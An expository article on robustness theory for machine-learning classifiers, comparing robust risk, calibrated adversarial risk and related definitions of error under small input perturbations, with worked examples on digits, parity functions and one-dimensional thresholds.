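# Calibrated adversarial risk and robust risk: why a classifier that resists perturbations can still disagree with a reference labelling

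## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and reference labels

Robust risk and calibrated adversarial risk both measure how often a small change to an input can make a machine-learning classifier err. Under robust risk, the classifier errs if it gives any point in a small neighbourhood of the input a different label from that of the original input. Calibrated adversarial risk instead compares the classifier's label at each point in the neighbourhood with a reference labelling, a function that gives the correct label of that point. The two measures are equal if small changes never alter the correct label, as most researchers studying robust classifiers assume. Near the boundary between two classes, however, a small change can alter the correct label, and a classifier can then avoid errors under robust risk only by mislabelling some of the perturbed inputs.

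### Classifiers and the ball around an input

A classifier is a function from inputs to a fixed set of labels. The input might be a photograph and the labels "panda" and "wombat", or the input might be a string of bits and the labels 0 and 1. Inputs come from a data distribution, which fixes how probable each one is. The inputs that can actually turn up form its support, and a great many conceivable inputs (an image of pure static, for a distribution of photographs) lie outside it. Each draw yields an input x and its label y. The standard risk of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels such a draw when nobody has tampered with it:

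Pr[f(x) ≠ y]

If f gets 97 of every 100 fresh photographs right, its standard risk is 3%.

An attacker may replace an input x with any input in the perturbation ball B(x, ε), which contains every input whose distance from x is at most the budget ε. The changes this allows depend heavily on how distance is measured. Pixel-wise distance (the L∞ norm) is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) uses common budgets for this distance: 0.3 on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With the second budget, an attacker may shift every colour value, but none by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Euclidean distance (L2) is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so a budget of 1 allows an attacker to turn one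 black pixel fully white or shift a hundred pixels by a tenth each. For bit strings, *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. With a budget of 1, the ball around 10110 contains that string and the five strings one flip away.

Most researchers use "adversarial example" to mean a point in the ball around x that the classifier gets wrong although it gets x right. Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda photograph that a network labels correctly, but labels "wombat" once an almost invisible amount of noise is added. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers a wider meaning: any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however far it is from a natural one. His example is a phone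 picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material".

### The assumption that small changes keep the label

Counting a classifier's mistakes inside the ball requires the correct labels there, but the dataset has a label only for x. Goodfellow explains that asking people to label every attack image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label of the clean image to all of its neighbours and choose ε so that the copies stay correct. On this account, ε should be as large as that condition allows, because a larger ball tests the classifier on more of the input space, and Goodfellow would test on all of it if he had a way to label it. He lists the idea that perturbations are kept small to escape the human eye as a common misconception.

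Diochnos and colleagues call this premise "truth proximity", and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) assumes that adversarial examples are "label-invariant". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state that the usual definition assumes that every point within ε of x keeps the label a perfect judge would give x. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) explicitly accepts a few wrong labels in exchange for avoiding human labelling by limiting the size of the perturbation.

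Researchers still work this way. *SORA* (2026), which studies a fast form of adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), keeps 8/255 for most of its datasets but uses 3/255 for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST to avoid accidentally changing true labels. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also attacks its models at 8/255. By one perceptual measure, this change is about as large as cropping two pixels off the picture and resizing it, and it is visible on close inspection in a minority of images. A visible change need not change the true label, since a picture of a panda with faint static over it still shows a panda.

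The premise can fail for handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues turn an MNIST image of a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. That is within the budgets that robustness papers typically report when they count altered pixels, so a classifier that passes the robustness test at such a budget must label both images "3", which is wrong for the second. This can happen with an ordinary 3 if it lies within 20 pixels of a 5.

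The same conclusion follows from figures that Goodfellow reports, without any clever attack. His table of close pairs from different classes includes a 4 and a 9 whose pixel-wise distance is 0.76. The pixel-by-pixel average of the two images lies 0.38 from each, and it cannot be both a 4 and a 9. So at a budget of 0.4, which Huang and colleagues also try, the ball around at least one of the two digits contains an image to which the copied label does not apply.

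Some distances handle this problem better than others. In the same table, another 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while uniform noise that leaves a 4 recognisable as a 4 moves it by 4.8. A Euclidean ball large enough to allow that much noise also allows the change from one digit to the other. Pixel-wise distance works better on digits because it stops an attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation on a few pixels to draw or erase a stroke. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that a complete fix is out of reach in general. A distance is aligned with the correct labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. Anybody who had such a distance could label every new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so building the distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

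*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) acknowledges that the premise that permitted perturbations preserve the label is unrealistic when inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. It instead requires them to preserve the label for all but a fraction γ of inputs. If γ is tiny, copying each input's label to its perturbed versions probably does little harm. But γ depends on the task and the perturbation budget, and in some simple tasks it is one half.

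### Candidates for the reference labelling

Another option is to use the correct label at each perturbed point instead of copying the original point's label. This requires a reference labelling g, a function that assigns the correct label to every possible input. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) calls g the base classifier, and other papers call it the oracle, the ground truth or the target concept. Some versions include an extra label for inputs that belong to none of the classes. Petersen and Zech let g return 0 for an image that shows neither a panda nor a wombat, and the oracle in Tramèr and colleagues has a "garbage class". Any application needs a source for g, and the possible sources differ most in whether they cover inputs that never occur in the data.

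For images, the obvious source of reference labels is a person, and Suggala and colleagues give the human visual system as their example. A person has the great advantage of being able to label images outside the support of the data distribution. The panda with added noise is not a photograph, so a distribution of photographs does not cover it, yet anybody can see that it is a panda. Petersen and Zech intend g as a model of this ability.

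Human reference labels can be expensive to collect, and they can be uncertain or wrong. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets aside the comparison with correct labels at perturbed points as typically not measurable, because researchers usually do not have those labels. People may also be unsure what a perturbed image shows, and the labelling interface in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* includes the option "It is unclear what this image shows". Goodfellow argues that human labellers may be the best approximation to the truth about an image but do not define it, since optical illusions fool them too. He would like to see classifiers that are harder to fool than people, but a human reference would count such a classifier as wrong where it corrects a human mistake.

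A known labelling rule, where one exists, avoids these problems. Diochnos and colleagues study monotone conjunctions, which label a string 1 if certain chosen bits (say, the first, fifth and eighth) are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Such a rule labels every string immediately and unambiguously, and because their data distribution is uniform over all strings, every string is in the support.

Label preservation also fails badly in this case. One string in eight has all three chosen bits at 1, and flipping any of them changes the correct label to 0. Three in eight have exactly one chosen bit at 0, and flipping that bit changes the correct label to 1. A single flip can therefore change the correct label for half of all strings.

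Nobody can write down such a rule for pandas. Malware detection falls in between. Goodfellow suggests perturbing a program only by transformations that preserve its function. Knowing that a transformation preserves function lets us give the perturbed program the same label as the original, though it doesn't tell us what that label is.

Theorists often use the Bayes-optimal classifier as the reference. It picks the more probable label at each input, so it has the lowest standard risk of any classifier. With labels −1 and 1, it predicts 1 when P(y = 1 | x) exceeds one half. If the labels are noisy, even this classifier sometimes errs. Suggala and colleagues consider it a reasonable reference because people often produce the labels, which makes the human the Bayes-optimal classifier for the task.

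The data distribution does not determine the probability of a label at an input that never occurs, so Suggala and colleagues define the Bayes-optimal classifier only on the support of the distribution. Two classifiers can therefore both be Bayes-optimal and disagree everywhere outside the support. The following example adds numbers to a case constructed by Petersen and Zech. All the data lie on a horizontal line segment from −1 to 1, and the correct label of any point in the plane is the sign of its horizontal coordinate x₁. A classifier that outputs the sign of 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂ labels every data point correctly, because x₂ is 0 on the segment. Its standard risk is zero, and it is Bayes-optimal. But its decision boundary is at a small angle to the segment, so moving the point (0.5, 0) down by 0.06 changes the output to −1, while the correct label is still 1. If this classifier were the reference,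 −1 would count as the correct label at the moved point.

Researchers have dealt with the gap in different ways. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) extends the Bayes-optimal classifier into a neighbourhood around each point of the support. In effect this copies labels outwards again, but only as far as a boundary between the classes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead excludes such points. A perturbation that moves an input outside the domain does not count as adversarial, because the classifier is not required to label inputs there. This is simple, but it depends heavily on how broadly the domain is defined. A domain of only photographs would exclude the noisy panda, which is what most people mean by an adversarial example.

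### Three meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" can be confusing because it has two other uses in machine learning. In the more familiar one, a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the pictures it labels "panda" with 80% confidence are pandas. Calibrated adversarial risk does not involve confidence.

The other use concerns the loss that a learning algorithm minimises. The error rate is the average of a loss that jumps between 0 and 1. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, points out that the derivative of this loss is zero wherever it exists, so methods that follow the slope cannot minimise it directly. Algorithms therefore minimise a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise, in the hope that this also reduces the error rate. A surrogate is calibrated if, at each input taken separately,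 driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the target error to its minimum. The corresponding property over the whole distribution is consistency.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), withdraw their earlier claim that calibration always implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues had found a counterexample, and the inference needs an extra condition that can fail when the learner must choose from a restricted class of functions. The paper's main negative result still holds. For linear classifiers and general distributions, no convex surrogate (the bowl-shaped kind that is easiest to minimise) is calibrated to the error under perturbation. When the two labels are about equally likely, convex losses favour scores near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can flip the prediction.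 Frank finds that if the learner may use any function and the data distribution has a density, a convex loss can still be consistent, provided that the best classifier under perturbation is unique in a suitable sense.

In both papers, though, the target error is measured against the original label y at every point of the ball. If the ball around a picture of a 3 contains a picture of a 5, "3" counts as the correct answer for both, and a surrogate could still be perfectly calibrated to that target error.

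Calibrated adversarial risk takes its name from the "calibrated robust error" of Huang and colleagues. Here "calibrated" means that the classifier errs at a perturbed point if its answer differs from the oracle's label for that same point. Huang and colleagues adopted this standard because ordinary adversarial training keeps the original label even when the perturbation changes the correct one. In their analysis, this is equivalent to adding noisy labels to the training data.

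So the dispute is only about balls in which the reference label changes. When changing 20 pixels has turned the 3 into a 5, the question is whether the classifier should give the label of the original picture or that of the altered one.

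## Four ways to define an error under perturbation

Let x be an input drawn from the data distribution, y its label in the dataset, and x′ any point in the ball B(x, ε). Whether a classifier f makes an error at x′ depends on what we compare f(x′) with. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by this choice: f(x), the correct label of x, or the correct label of x′. Suggala and colleagues add a fourth definition, with extra conditions on both points.

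### The formulas

Prediction-change risk compares f(x′) with f(x):

Pr[∃ x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f(x′) ≠ f(x)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so this is the probability that the ball around a random input contains at least one point where f's output differs from its output at that input. The formula does not use the correct label.

Robust risk puts the label of the original input in place of f(x):

Pr[∃ x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f(x′) ≠ y]

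If the labels contain no noise, y is the same as g(x).

Calibrated adversarial risk uses the reference label of the perturbed point:

Pr[∃ x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f(x′) ≠ g(x′)]

Base-classifier adversarial risk has three conditions:

Pr[f(x) = g(x), and ∃ x′ ∈ B(x, ε): g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)]

Suggala and colleagues write this as the average of the loss at x′ minus the loss at x, where the loss is 1 if f disagrees with g(x) and 0 if it agrees. The attacker picks the x′ that makes this difference largest among points where the reference keeps its label. If f is right at x, the difference is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails. If f is wrong at x, the largest possible difference is 0. The average is therefore the probability above.

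The four definitions give different results for the picture of a 3 that 20 altered pixels turn into a 5, when only that perturbed point is considered. If the classifier answers "3", it errs only under calibrated risk. If it answers "5", it errs under prediction-change risk and robust risk. If the perturbation is faint static and the picture still shows a 3, a classifier that switches from "3" to "8" errs under all four.

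When ε is 0, the ball contains only x. Robust risk then equals the standard risk, and so does calibrated risk if the labels are free of noise. The other two definitions give 0, so they leave out ordinary mistakes and have to be read alongside the standard risk.

### What different papers call them

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study how much data and computation a learner needs to become robust. They call calibrated risk "exact in the ball", because the classifier has to match the target throughout the ball. They call robust risk "constant in the ball", because the classifier has to give the correct label of x at every point in the ball. The table matches these names to those in three other papers.

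| Name used here | Diochnos and colleagues | Suggala and colleagues | Gourdeau and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change risk | prediction-change (PC) risk | no name | no name | no name |
| Robust risk | corrupted-instance (CI) risk | adversarial "smooth" risk, after subtracting the standard risk | constant-in-the-ball robust risk | robust error |
| Calibrated adversarial risk | error-region (ER) risk | no name | exact-in-the-ball robust risk | calibrated robust error |
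| Base-classifier adversarial risk | strong adversarial risk (a paraphrase) | adversarial risk | no name | no name |

The unqualified term "adversarial risk" is ambiguous because Suggala and colleagues use it for their own definition and many other papers use it for robust risk. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, lists the definitions under the heading "Definition zoo" and warns that confusing them has led to claims that look contradictory but aren't.

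The entry "strong adversarial risk" needs a caveat. Diochnos and colleagues describe Suggala and colleagues' condition as requiring f(x′) to differ from both g(x) and g(x′), and note that the original also subtracts the standard risk. This description is accurate when there are two labels, because f(x′) can then differ from both reference labels only if g(x) and g(x′) are equal, which is the condition that Suggala and colleagues impose. Subtracting the standard risk then removes the inputs that f already got wrong, and the two versions give the same number.

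With three or more labels, the original wording and the paraphrase can differ. Suppose the classifier labels the 3 correctly but answers "8" for the picture that now shows a 5. The paraphrase counts this as an error because 8 differs from both 3 and 5, but the original wording does not, because the reference label has changed. Suggala and colleagues state their definition only for two labels and say that the extension to more is straightforward, so they may never have intended to excuse the "8". For that extension, the paraphrase seems the better choice, since "8" is wrong for both pictures.

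### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions under which the choice of definition makes no difference. They are initial correctness, meaning f(x) = g(x), and truth proximity, meaning g keeps the same label throughout the ball. Under both conditions, f(x), g(x) and g(x′) are the same label, so comparing f(x′) with any of them gives the same result. The extra conditions in base-classifier risk then hold automatically.

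Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions nearly hold in practice, because classifiers are accurate and perturbations are small. They conclude that prediction-change, robust and calibrated risk tend to be nearly equivalent.

That is plausible for photographs at a small budget, but the two conditions have different effects. Initial correctness makes prediction-change risk equal to robust risk. If a classifier has a standard risk of 3%, those two risks can differ by at most 3 percentage points. Truth proximity makes robust risk equal to calibrated risk. It depends only on the reference, the data and the ball, so making the classifier more accurate does not help it hold.

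One way to make the definitions agree is therefore to change the perturbation ball. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* scales the permitted perturbations around each input so that the true label stays constant inside the permitted set. The paper then proves that wherever f departs from the original label in that set, it also disagrees with the true label of the perturbed point. However, choosing such a set requires some knowledge of where the true label changes.

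### Recovering the label of a corrupted input

Robust risk suits a task where x′ is a damaged copy of x and the user wants the true label of x. Diochnos and colleagues chose the name "corrupted instance" because the classifier has to find the original's label while seeing only the corrupted version.

Suppose a customer writes a 3 on a cheque, and a smudge on the scanner makes it look like a 5 to anyone who reads it. The bank wants the amount the customer wrote. Here g(x′) is 5, and a classifier that matches it would cause the bank to pay the wrong amount. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* gives a similar example from medicine, where imaging equipment adds noise that varies between hospitals. The noise changes the scan but not the patient's disease.

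Robust risk also has practical advantages. A researcher can test whether an attack on x has succeeded using only the classifier and the label that came with x. Gourdeau and colleagues add that the definition still works when no target function exists. If two people give different labels to identical copies of a blurry digit, no function g can reproduce both labels, but robust risk uses whichever y comes with each draw. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that robust risk is never lower than standard risk, because x lies in its own ball. A classifier therefore can't achieve a low robust risk by being consistently wrong.

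The main objection to robust risk is that it can penalise the reference itself. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with parity functions, which add up the bits at certain chosen positions and give the label 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even (or the other way round). For example, if the string is 10110 and the chosen positions are 1, 3 and 4, the bits sum to 3, so the label is 1. Flipping the third bit lowers the sum to 2, which changes the label to 0.

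The same thing happens for every string, since flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the parity. So at any budget of 1 or more, every input has a neighbour with a different correct label, and the robust risk of the correct labelling, measured against itself, is 1, the worst possible score. A classifier that always answers 0 does better. If all strings are equally likely, it labels half of them correctly, and no attack can change its answer, so its robust risk is 1/2.

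Parity has this problem even though it isn't hard to learn. Gourdeau and colleagues note that a learner can identify it exactly by asking for the labels of n strings it chooses, where n is the length of a string. The problem also extends beyond parity. In a bounded input space, any classifier with zero robust risk must be constant if the budget is large enough. Even at smaller budgets, zero robust risk is possible only if the balls around inputs of one class never overlap the balls around inputs of the other.

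Whether a robust risk of 1 is reasonable for the parity classifier depends on the task. If the string is a message and an attacker has flipped a bit in transit, the receiver can't recover the original parity. Reading off the parity of the received string always fails against such an attacker, so a robust risk of 1 is correct. If the classifier's task is to state the parity of the string it is given, it never makes a mistake, and a robust risk of 1 is badly misleading.

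### Agreeing with the reference at every point

For that second task, calibrated risk gives the right answer. A perfect copy of the reference has a calibrated risk of 0 at every budget, since no attacker can find a point where the two disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer this definition because they want the attacker's power to come from making the classifier and the target differ. Diochnos and colleagues prefer it because, of their three main definitions, it is the only one that guarantees that x′ is misclassified.

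A near-perfect copy of the reference gets much less protection. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if any classifier and reference disagree on 1% of uniformly random n-bit strings, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n bits can raise the calibrated risk to 50%. Changing about 2.34√n bits is enough to raise it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that means about 117 and 234 changes. This is because, when n is large, nearly every string is fairly close to any set that contains 1% of the strings, including the set where the classifier is wrong.

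It is unclear how much of this applies to images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that real image classes become more confined to small regions of the input space as resolution grows, which undermines the assumptions behind such proofs. But adversarial examples still became easier to construct at higher resolution in their experiments, so the geometry may not be the whole explanation.

The more immediate problem is the number of reference labels that calibrated risk requires. Even for 100-bit strings, a ball of radius 5 contains more than 79 million strings. Computing robust risk exactly could mean checking just as many points, but a program can do that by running f. Calibrated risk also needs the reference label at each point, and if a person has to provide the labels, collecting 79 million of them around a single input is impractical.

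With continuous inputs, the ball contains infinitely many points. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that even if a learner can obtain the label of any point, it is unclear how to evaluate either risk without strong assumptions about the functions involved. Finding a disagreement proves that an attack exists, but a search that finds none does not rule one out. When Huang and colleagues turn calibrated risk into a training objective, they have to use an approximation because the oracle is unknown.

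Diochnos and colleagues answer that defining a risk is separate from estimating it, so calibrated risk can be the goal even if researchers have to use robust risk or prediction-change risk as a stand-in. This seems right, but the stand-in is least reliable for inputs near a class boundary, where the choice of definition matters most.

### Two risks that a constant classifier brings to zero

Prediction-change risk is the easiest of the four to measure because it needs no correct labels. It therefore suits certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's prediction stays the same throughout a ball. Zhao defines both the certificate and the "local robust radius", the distance to the nearest change of prediction, using only the classifier f.

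For a linear classifier, the Euclidean radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so we can compute it without knowing whether the classifier's answer is correct. The tilted classifier from the background section outputs the sign of 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂. At the point (0.5, 0), its score is 0.05 and its weight vector has length 0.906, so its answer cannot change within a distance of about 0.055.

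The weakness of prediction-change risk is that it doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* points out that a network giving the same wrong answer to every input has a prediction-change risk of 0. Conversely, a classifier that mislabels x but labels all its neighbours correctly is penalised for those correct answers.

Base-classifier risk avoids that penalty because it leaves out every input that f gets wrong before any perturbation. Suggala and colleagues argue that these mistakes are standard errors, and that adversarial risk should measure only the errors the attacker adds. Separating the two is useful in training, where they minimise the standard risk plus a multiple of the adversarial risk. The definition also gives the parity function zero adversarial risk, because when f and g are the same, f can't differ from g(x) at a point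 where g keeps its label.

But a constant classifier also has a base-classifier risk of 0, because if it is right at x and the reference label is the same at x′, it is right at x′ as well. More generally, Suggala and colleagues' definition ignores every perturbation that changes the reference label. With good reason, it counts no error when a picture of a 3 is altered into a 5 and the classifier answers "5". But it also counts no error when the classifier still answers "3". The standard risk includes that mistake only if pictures like the altered one appear in the data. The definition doesn't reduce the labelling required either, because finding out which perturbations to ignore requires the reference label at x′.

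### What researchers use now

Most of the recent work considered here uses robust risk. When authors explain this choice, they usually say that they have no labels for perturbed points. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026, first released in November 2025), Hsu, Chen and colleagues compare many models that are about equally accurate on the same data. They say they use the constant-in-the-ball definition rather than the exact one because the true label of the perturbed sample is unknown. Liu gives the same reason, and includes error-region accuracy only for completeness.

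The choice of definition affects how to read the results. Hsu and colleagues prove that rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules, are fragile. For example, a list for loan applications might start with the rule "if the applicant has defaulted before, predict 0", where 0 means that the applicant won't repay. The list might correctly predict 1 for an applicant with no past default, but changing that one entry to "yes" makes it predict 0. The proof uses flips of this kind, and they conclude that balanced datasets are unlikely to permit robust models.

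If the altered entry is a clerk's typing mistake, the applicant will still repay, and the list has made a real error. But if the altered record describes a different applicant, who really has defaulted, 0 may well be correct. Even a rule list that matched the true pattern of repayment perfectly would be fragile under the first reading, for the same reason that parity is. So the theorem is a good reason to worry about corrupted records, but it doesn't establish how often such a list would be wrong about the record it actually receives.

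Researchers still use prediction change when they want a property of the classifier alone. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, call a classifier robust if, with high probability, it gives a random input and all nearby points the same label. They bound the probability that some nearby point gets a different label, which they call the "boundary volume". A constant classifier has a boundary volume of 0, so they separately require the classifier to be accurate.

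In learning theory, the original label remains the usual standard. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) uses a loss that counts an error when the classifier mislabels x or when x lies too close to its decision boundary. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) likewise compares the classifier's prediction at every permitted perturbation with the original input's label. In one of its constructions, the target function has zero robust risk, so no permitted perturbation changes the target's label. With that target as the reference, robust risk and calibrated risk are equal. A parity function could not be the target if an attacker can flip one bit, because any single flip changes its output.

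## Which inputs each definition counts as vulnerable

Assume for now that the labels contain no noise, so that y = g(x). Robust risk and calibrated adversarial risk can then differ only on the reference-change set M, which contains every input x whose ball includes a point that the reference g labels differently from x. How much the two risks differ depends on how the classifier f labels points inside those balls.

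### What can happen at one perturbed point

When f labels an input x correctly, f and g may each give the same label or a different one at any point x′ in the ball around x. If there are only two labels, this makes four cases. The table shows which definitions count an error at x′.

| At the perturbed point x′ | Prediction-change risk | Robust risk | Calibrated risk | Base-classifier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
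| f and g both keep the original label | no | no | no | no |
| f changes and g keeps it (sensitivity error) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| f keeps it and g changes (invariance error) | no | no | yes | no |
| f and g both change | yes | yes | no | no |

A classifier makes a sensitivity error if faint static changes its prediction from "3" to "8". It makes an invariance error if it still predicts "3" after 20 altered pixels have turned the picture into a 5. In the last row, f labels x′ correctly, but robust risk and prediction-change risk both count an error.

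Liu similarly separates irrelevant perturbations, which leave the true class unchanged, from relevant ones, which change it. Liu wants a model to be robust against irrelevant perturbations and non-robust against relevant ones. Calibrated risk is the only one of the four definitions that fits this aim in every row.

If f is wrong at x itself, the table doesn't apply. Robust risk and calibrated risk both count x, and base-classifier risk leaves it out. Prediction-change risk counts x only if f gives a different answer elsewhere in the ball, so this risk is never higher than robust risk.

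*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* uses a definition that falls between these. It requires an adversarial perturbation to keep the true label, as base-classifier risk does, but it treats a perturbation of zero as adversarial if f is already wrong at x. With a fixed ball, it therefore counts the inputs that f misclassifies plus those that base-classifier risk counts. Robust risk and calibrated risk both count all of these inputs, so neither is ever smaller than the sum of standard risk and base-classifier risk.

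### The exact difference

An input counts as vulnerable if at least one point in its ball counts as an error, so we have to consider the whole ball around each input when we compare robust and calibrated risk. We can make this comparison using only the two definitions.

Outside M, g gives the same label throughout the ball, so the two risks count exactly the same inputs.

The inputs that only calibrated risk counts are the members x of M for which f gives the label g(x) at every point of the ball around x. Suppose first that only calibrated risk counts x. Then f gives the label g(x) on the whole ball, since robust risk doesn't count x, but f disagrees with g at some point of the ball, since calibrated risk does. The label g gives at that point must differ from g(x), so x is in M. Conversely, if x is in M and f gives the label g(x) on the whole ball, then f disagrees with g wherever g changes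 its label, so only calibrated risk counts x.

Suppose instead that only robust risk counts the input. Then f agrees with g at every point of the ball, but at some point f's label differs from g(x). Since f and g agree there, g's label has changed too, so x is again in M. The inputs that only robust risk counts are therefore the members of M on whose whole ball f equals g. Subtracting gives

calibrated risk − robust risk = Pr[x ∈ M, and f(x′) = g(x) for all x′ ∈ B(x, ε)] − Pr[x ∈ M, and f(x′) = g(x′) for all x′ ∈ B(x, ε)]

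This holds for any number of labels and any distance. Both probabilities on the right are at most P(M), the probability that a random input falls in M, so the two risks differ by at most P(M).

P(M) is Pr[∃ x′ ∈ B(x, ε): g(x′) ≠ g(x)], which is the formula for robust risk with the reference g in place of the classifier. So for any classifier, the two risks differ by at most the reference's own robust risk, measured against its own labels. At a budget of one flip, P(M) is 1/2 for the conjunction of three bits from the background section. For parity it is 1, so the bound is trivial, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

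A P(M) of 0 amounts to truth proximity, which makes the two risks equal. Suggala and colleagues call this the "margin condition", with the Bayes-optimal classifier as the reference, and need it for one of their results about the usual definition of adversarial risk. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that robust risk relies on a strong assumption about the data, such as a margin between the classes, or on target functions whose labels are stable. P(M) measures how badly that assumption fails. It cannot shrink as the budget grows, because a larger ball contains every point of a smaller one. If the ball covers the whole input space, P(M) is 1 for any reference that uses more than one label.

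Label noise loosens the bound to P(M) + η, where η is the fraction of inputs whose dataset label differs from g(x), because the two risks can also differ on those inputs.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the sum of the two risks. Take any input in M. If robust risk doesn't count it, then f keeps the original label on the whole ball, and calibrated risk counts it. So at least one of them counts every input in M, and

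robust risk + calibrated risk ≥ P(M)

If P(M) is 0.30, no classifier can bring both risks below 0.15. Unless label changes inside the ball are rare, a developer who doesn't know which definition suits the task can't avoid choosing between them by training a classifier that does well under both.

One estimate of P(M) would apply to every classifier on the task. But if an attack search finds label-changing perturbations for 5% of inputs, we know only that P(M) is at least 0.05, which isn't enough to conclude that the two risks are close.

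### A classifier with zero robust risk that is still wrong

In Example A, the inputs are real numbers, half drawn uniformly from [−2, −1] and half from [0.2, 1.2]. The perturbation budget is 0.5. The reference labelling is positive for numbers that are at least 0 and negative otherwise. The classifier f uses the same rule with the boundary at −0.4.

An attacker can move a point from the left interval no higher than −0.5, which f still labels negative, and a point from the right interval no lower than −0.3, which f still labels positive. The robust risk of f is therefore 0, as are its standard risk, prediction-change risk and base-classifier risk.

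But f and g disagree on every number from −0.4 up to 0. An attacker can push an input from the right interval into this region if the input is within 0.5 of 0, so inputs between 0.2 and 0.5 are vulnerable. These make up 0.3 of a total length of 2, so the calibrated risk of f is 0.15.

The reference has the reverse scores. Its calibrated risk is 0, and its robust risk is 0.15 because the correct label changes within the balls around the same inputs, those between 0.2 and 0.5. These inputs make up all of M, so for both f and g the two risks differ by the full amount that the bound allows. Gourdeau and colleagues draw a similar case, with a robust risk of 0 and a positive calibrated risk, to show that neither risk is always larger.

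Whether f is worse than g here depends on where g's labels come from. The boundary of f lies halfway between the two intervals, where a method that keeps as far as possible from the data would put it. There are no data between −0.4 and 0, and all of the 0.15 comes from labels that g assigns where there are no data. If a person can see that the input −0.1 is negative, then f makes a real mistake that an attacker can exploit. If g is just one Bayes-optimal classifier among many, there is no more reason to put the boundary at 0 than at −0.4. We could then take f as the reference instead, and its calibrated risk would also be 0.

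### A boundary slightly out of place

Example B has no gap between the classes. The input x is uniform on [−5, 5], and the budget is again 0.5. The reference labels x positive when x ≥ 0, and the classifier labels it positive when x ≥ t.

With t = 0.2, f is wrong on the numbers from 0 up to 0.2, so its standard risk is 0.02. The next table splits the inputs near the boundary into four stretches.

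| Inputs | Probability | Prediction-change risk | Robust risk | Calibrated risk | Base-classifier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.3 | 0.02 | no | no | yes | no |
| −0.3 to 0 | 0.03 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.02 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.05 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Total risk | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

M consists of the inputs within 0.5 of the reference boundary, so P(M) is 0.10. The difference of 0.02 between calibrated and robust risk comes from the first stretch. From −0.4, for example, an attacker can reach 0.1, where the correct label is positive, but can't reach 0.2, where f's output becomes positive. So f's label stays the same throughout the ball around −0.4, while g's label changes.

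In the second stretch, robust risk and calibrated risk both count the input −0.1, but for opposite reasons, so their agreement does not mean they have found the same error. An attacker can move the input to 0.3, where f and g both assign the label "positive". Robust risk counts this as an error even though f labels 0.3 correctly. An attacker can also move the input to 0.1, where f assigns "negative" and g assigns "positive". Calibrated risk counts this as an error, while robust risk treats it as a success. Base-classifier risk leaves the input out because the ball contains no sensitivity error.

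Now move f's boundary towards the reference boundary.

| Boundary t of f | Standard risk | Prediction-change risk | Robust risk | Calibrated risk | Base-classifier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1001 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Robust risk is the same for a perfect classifier and one that gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong, so here it is useful only alongside the standard risk.

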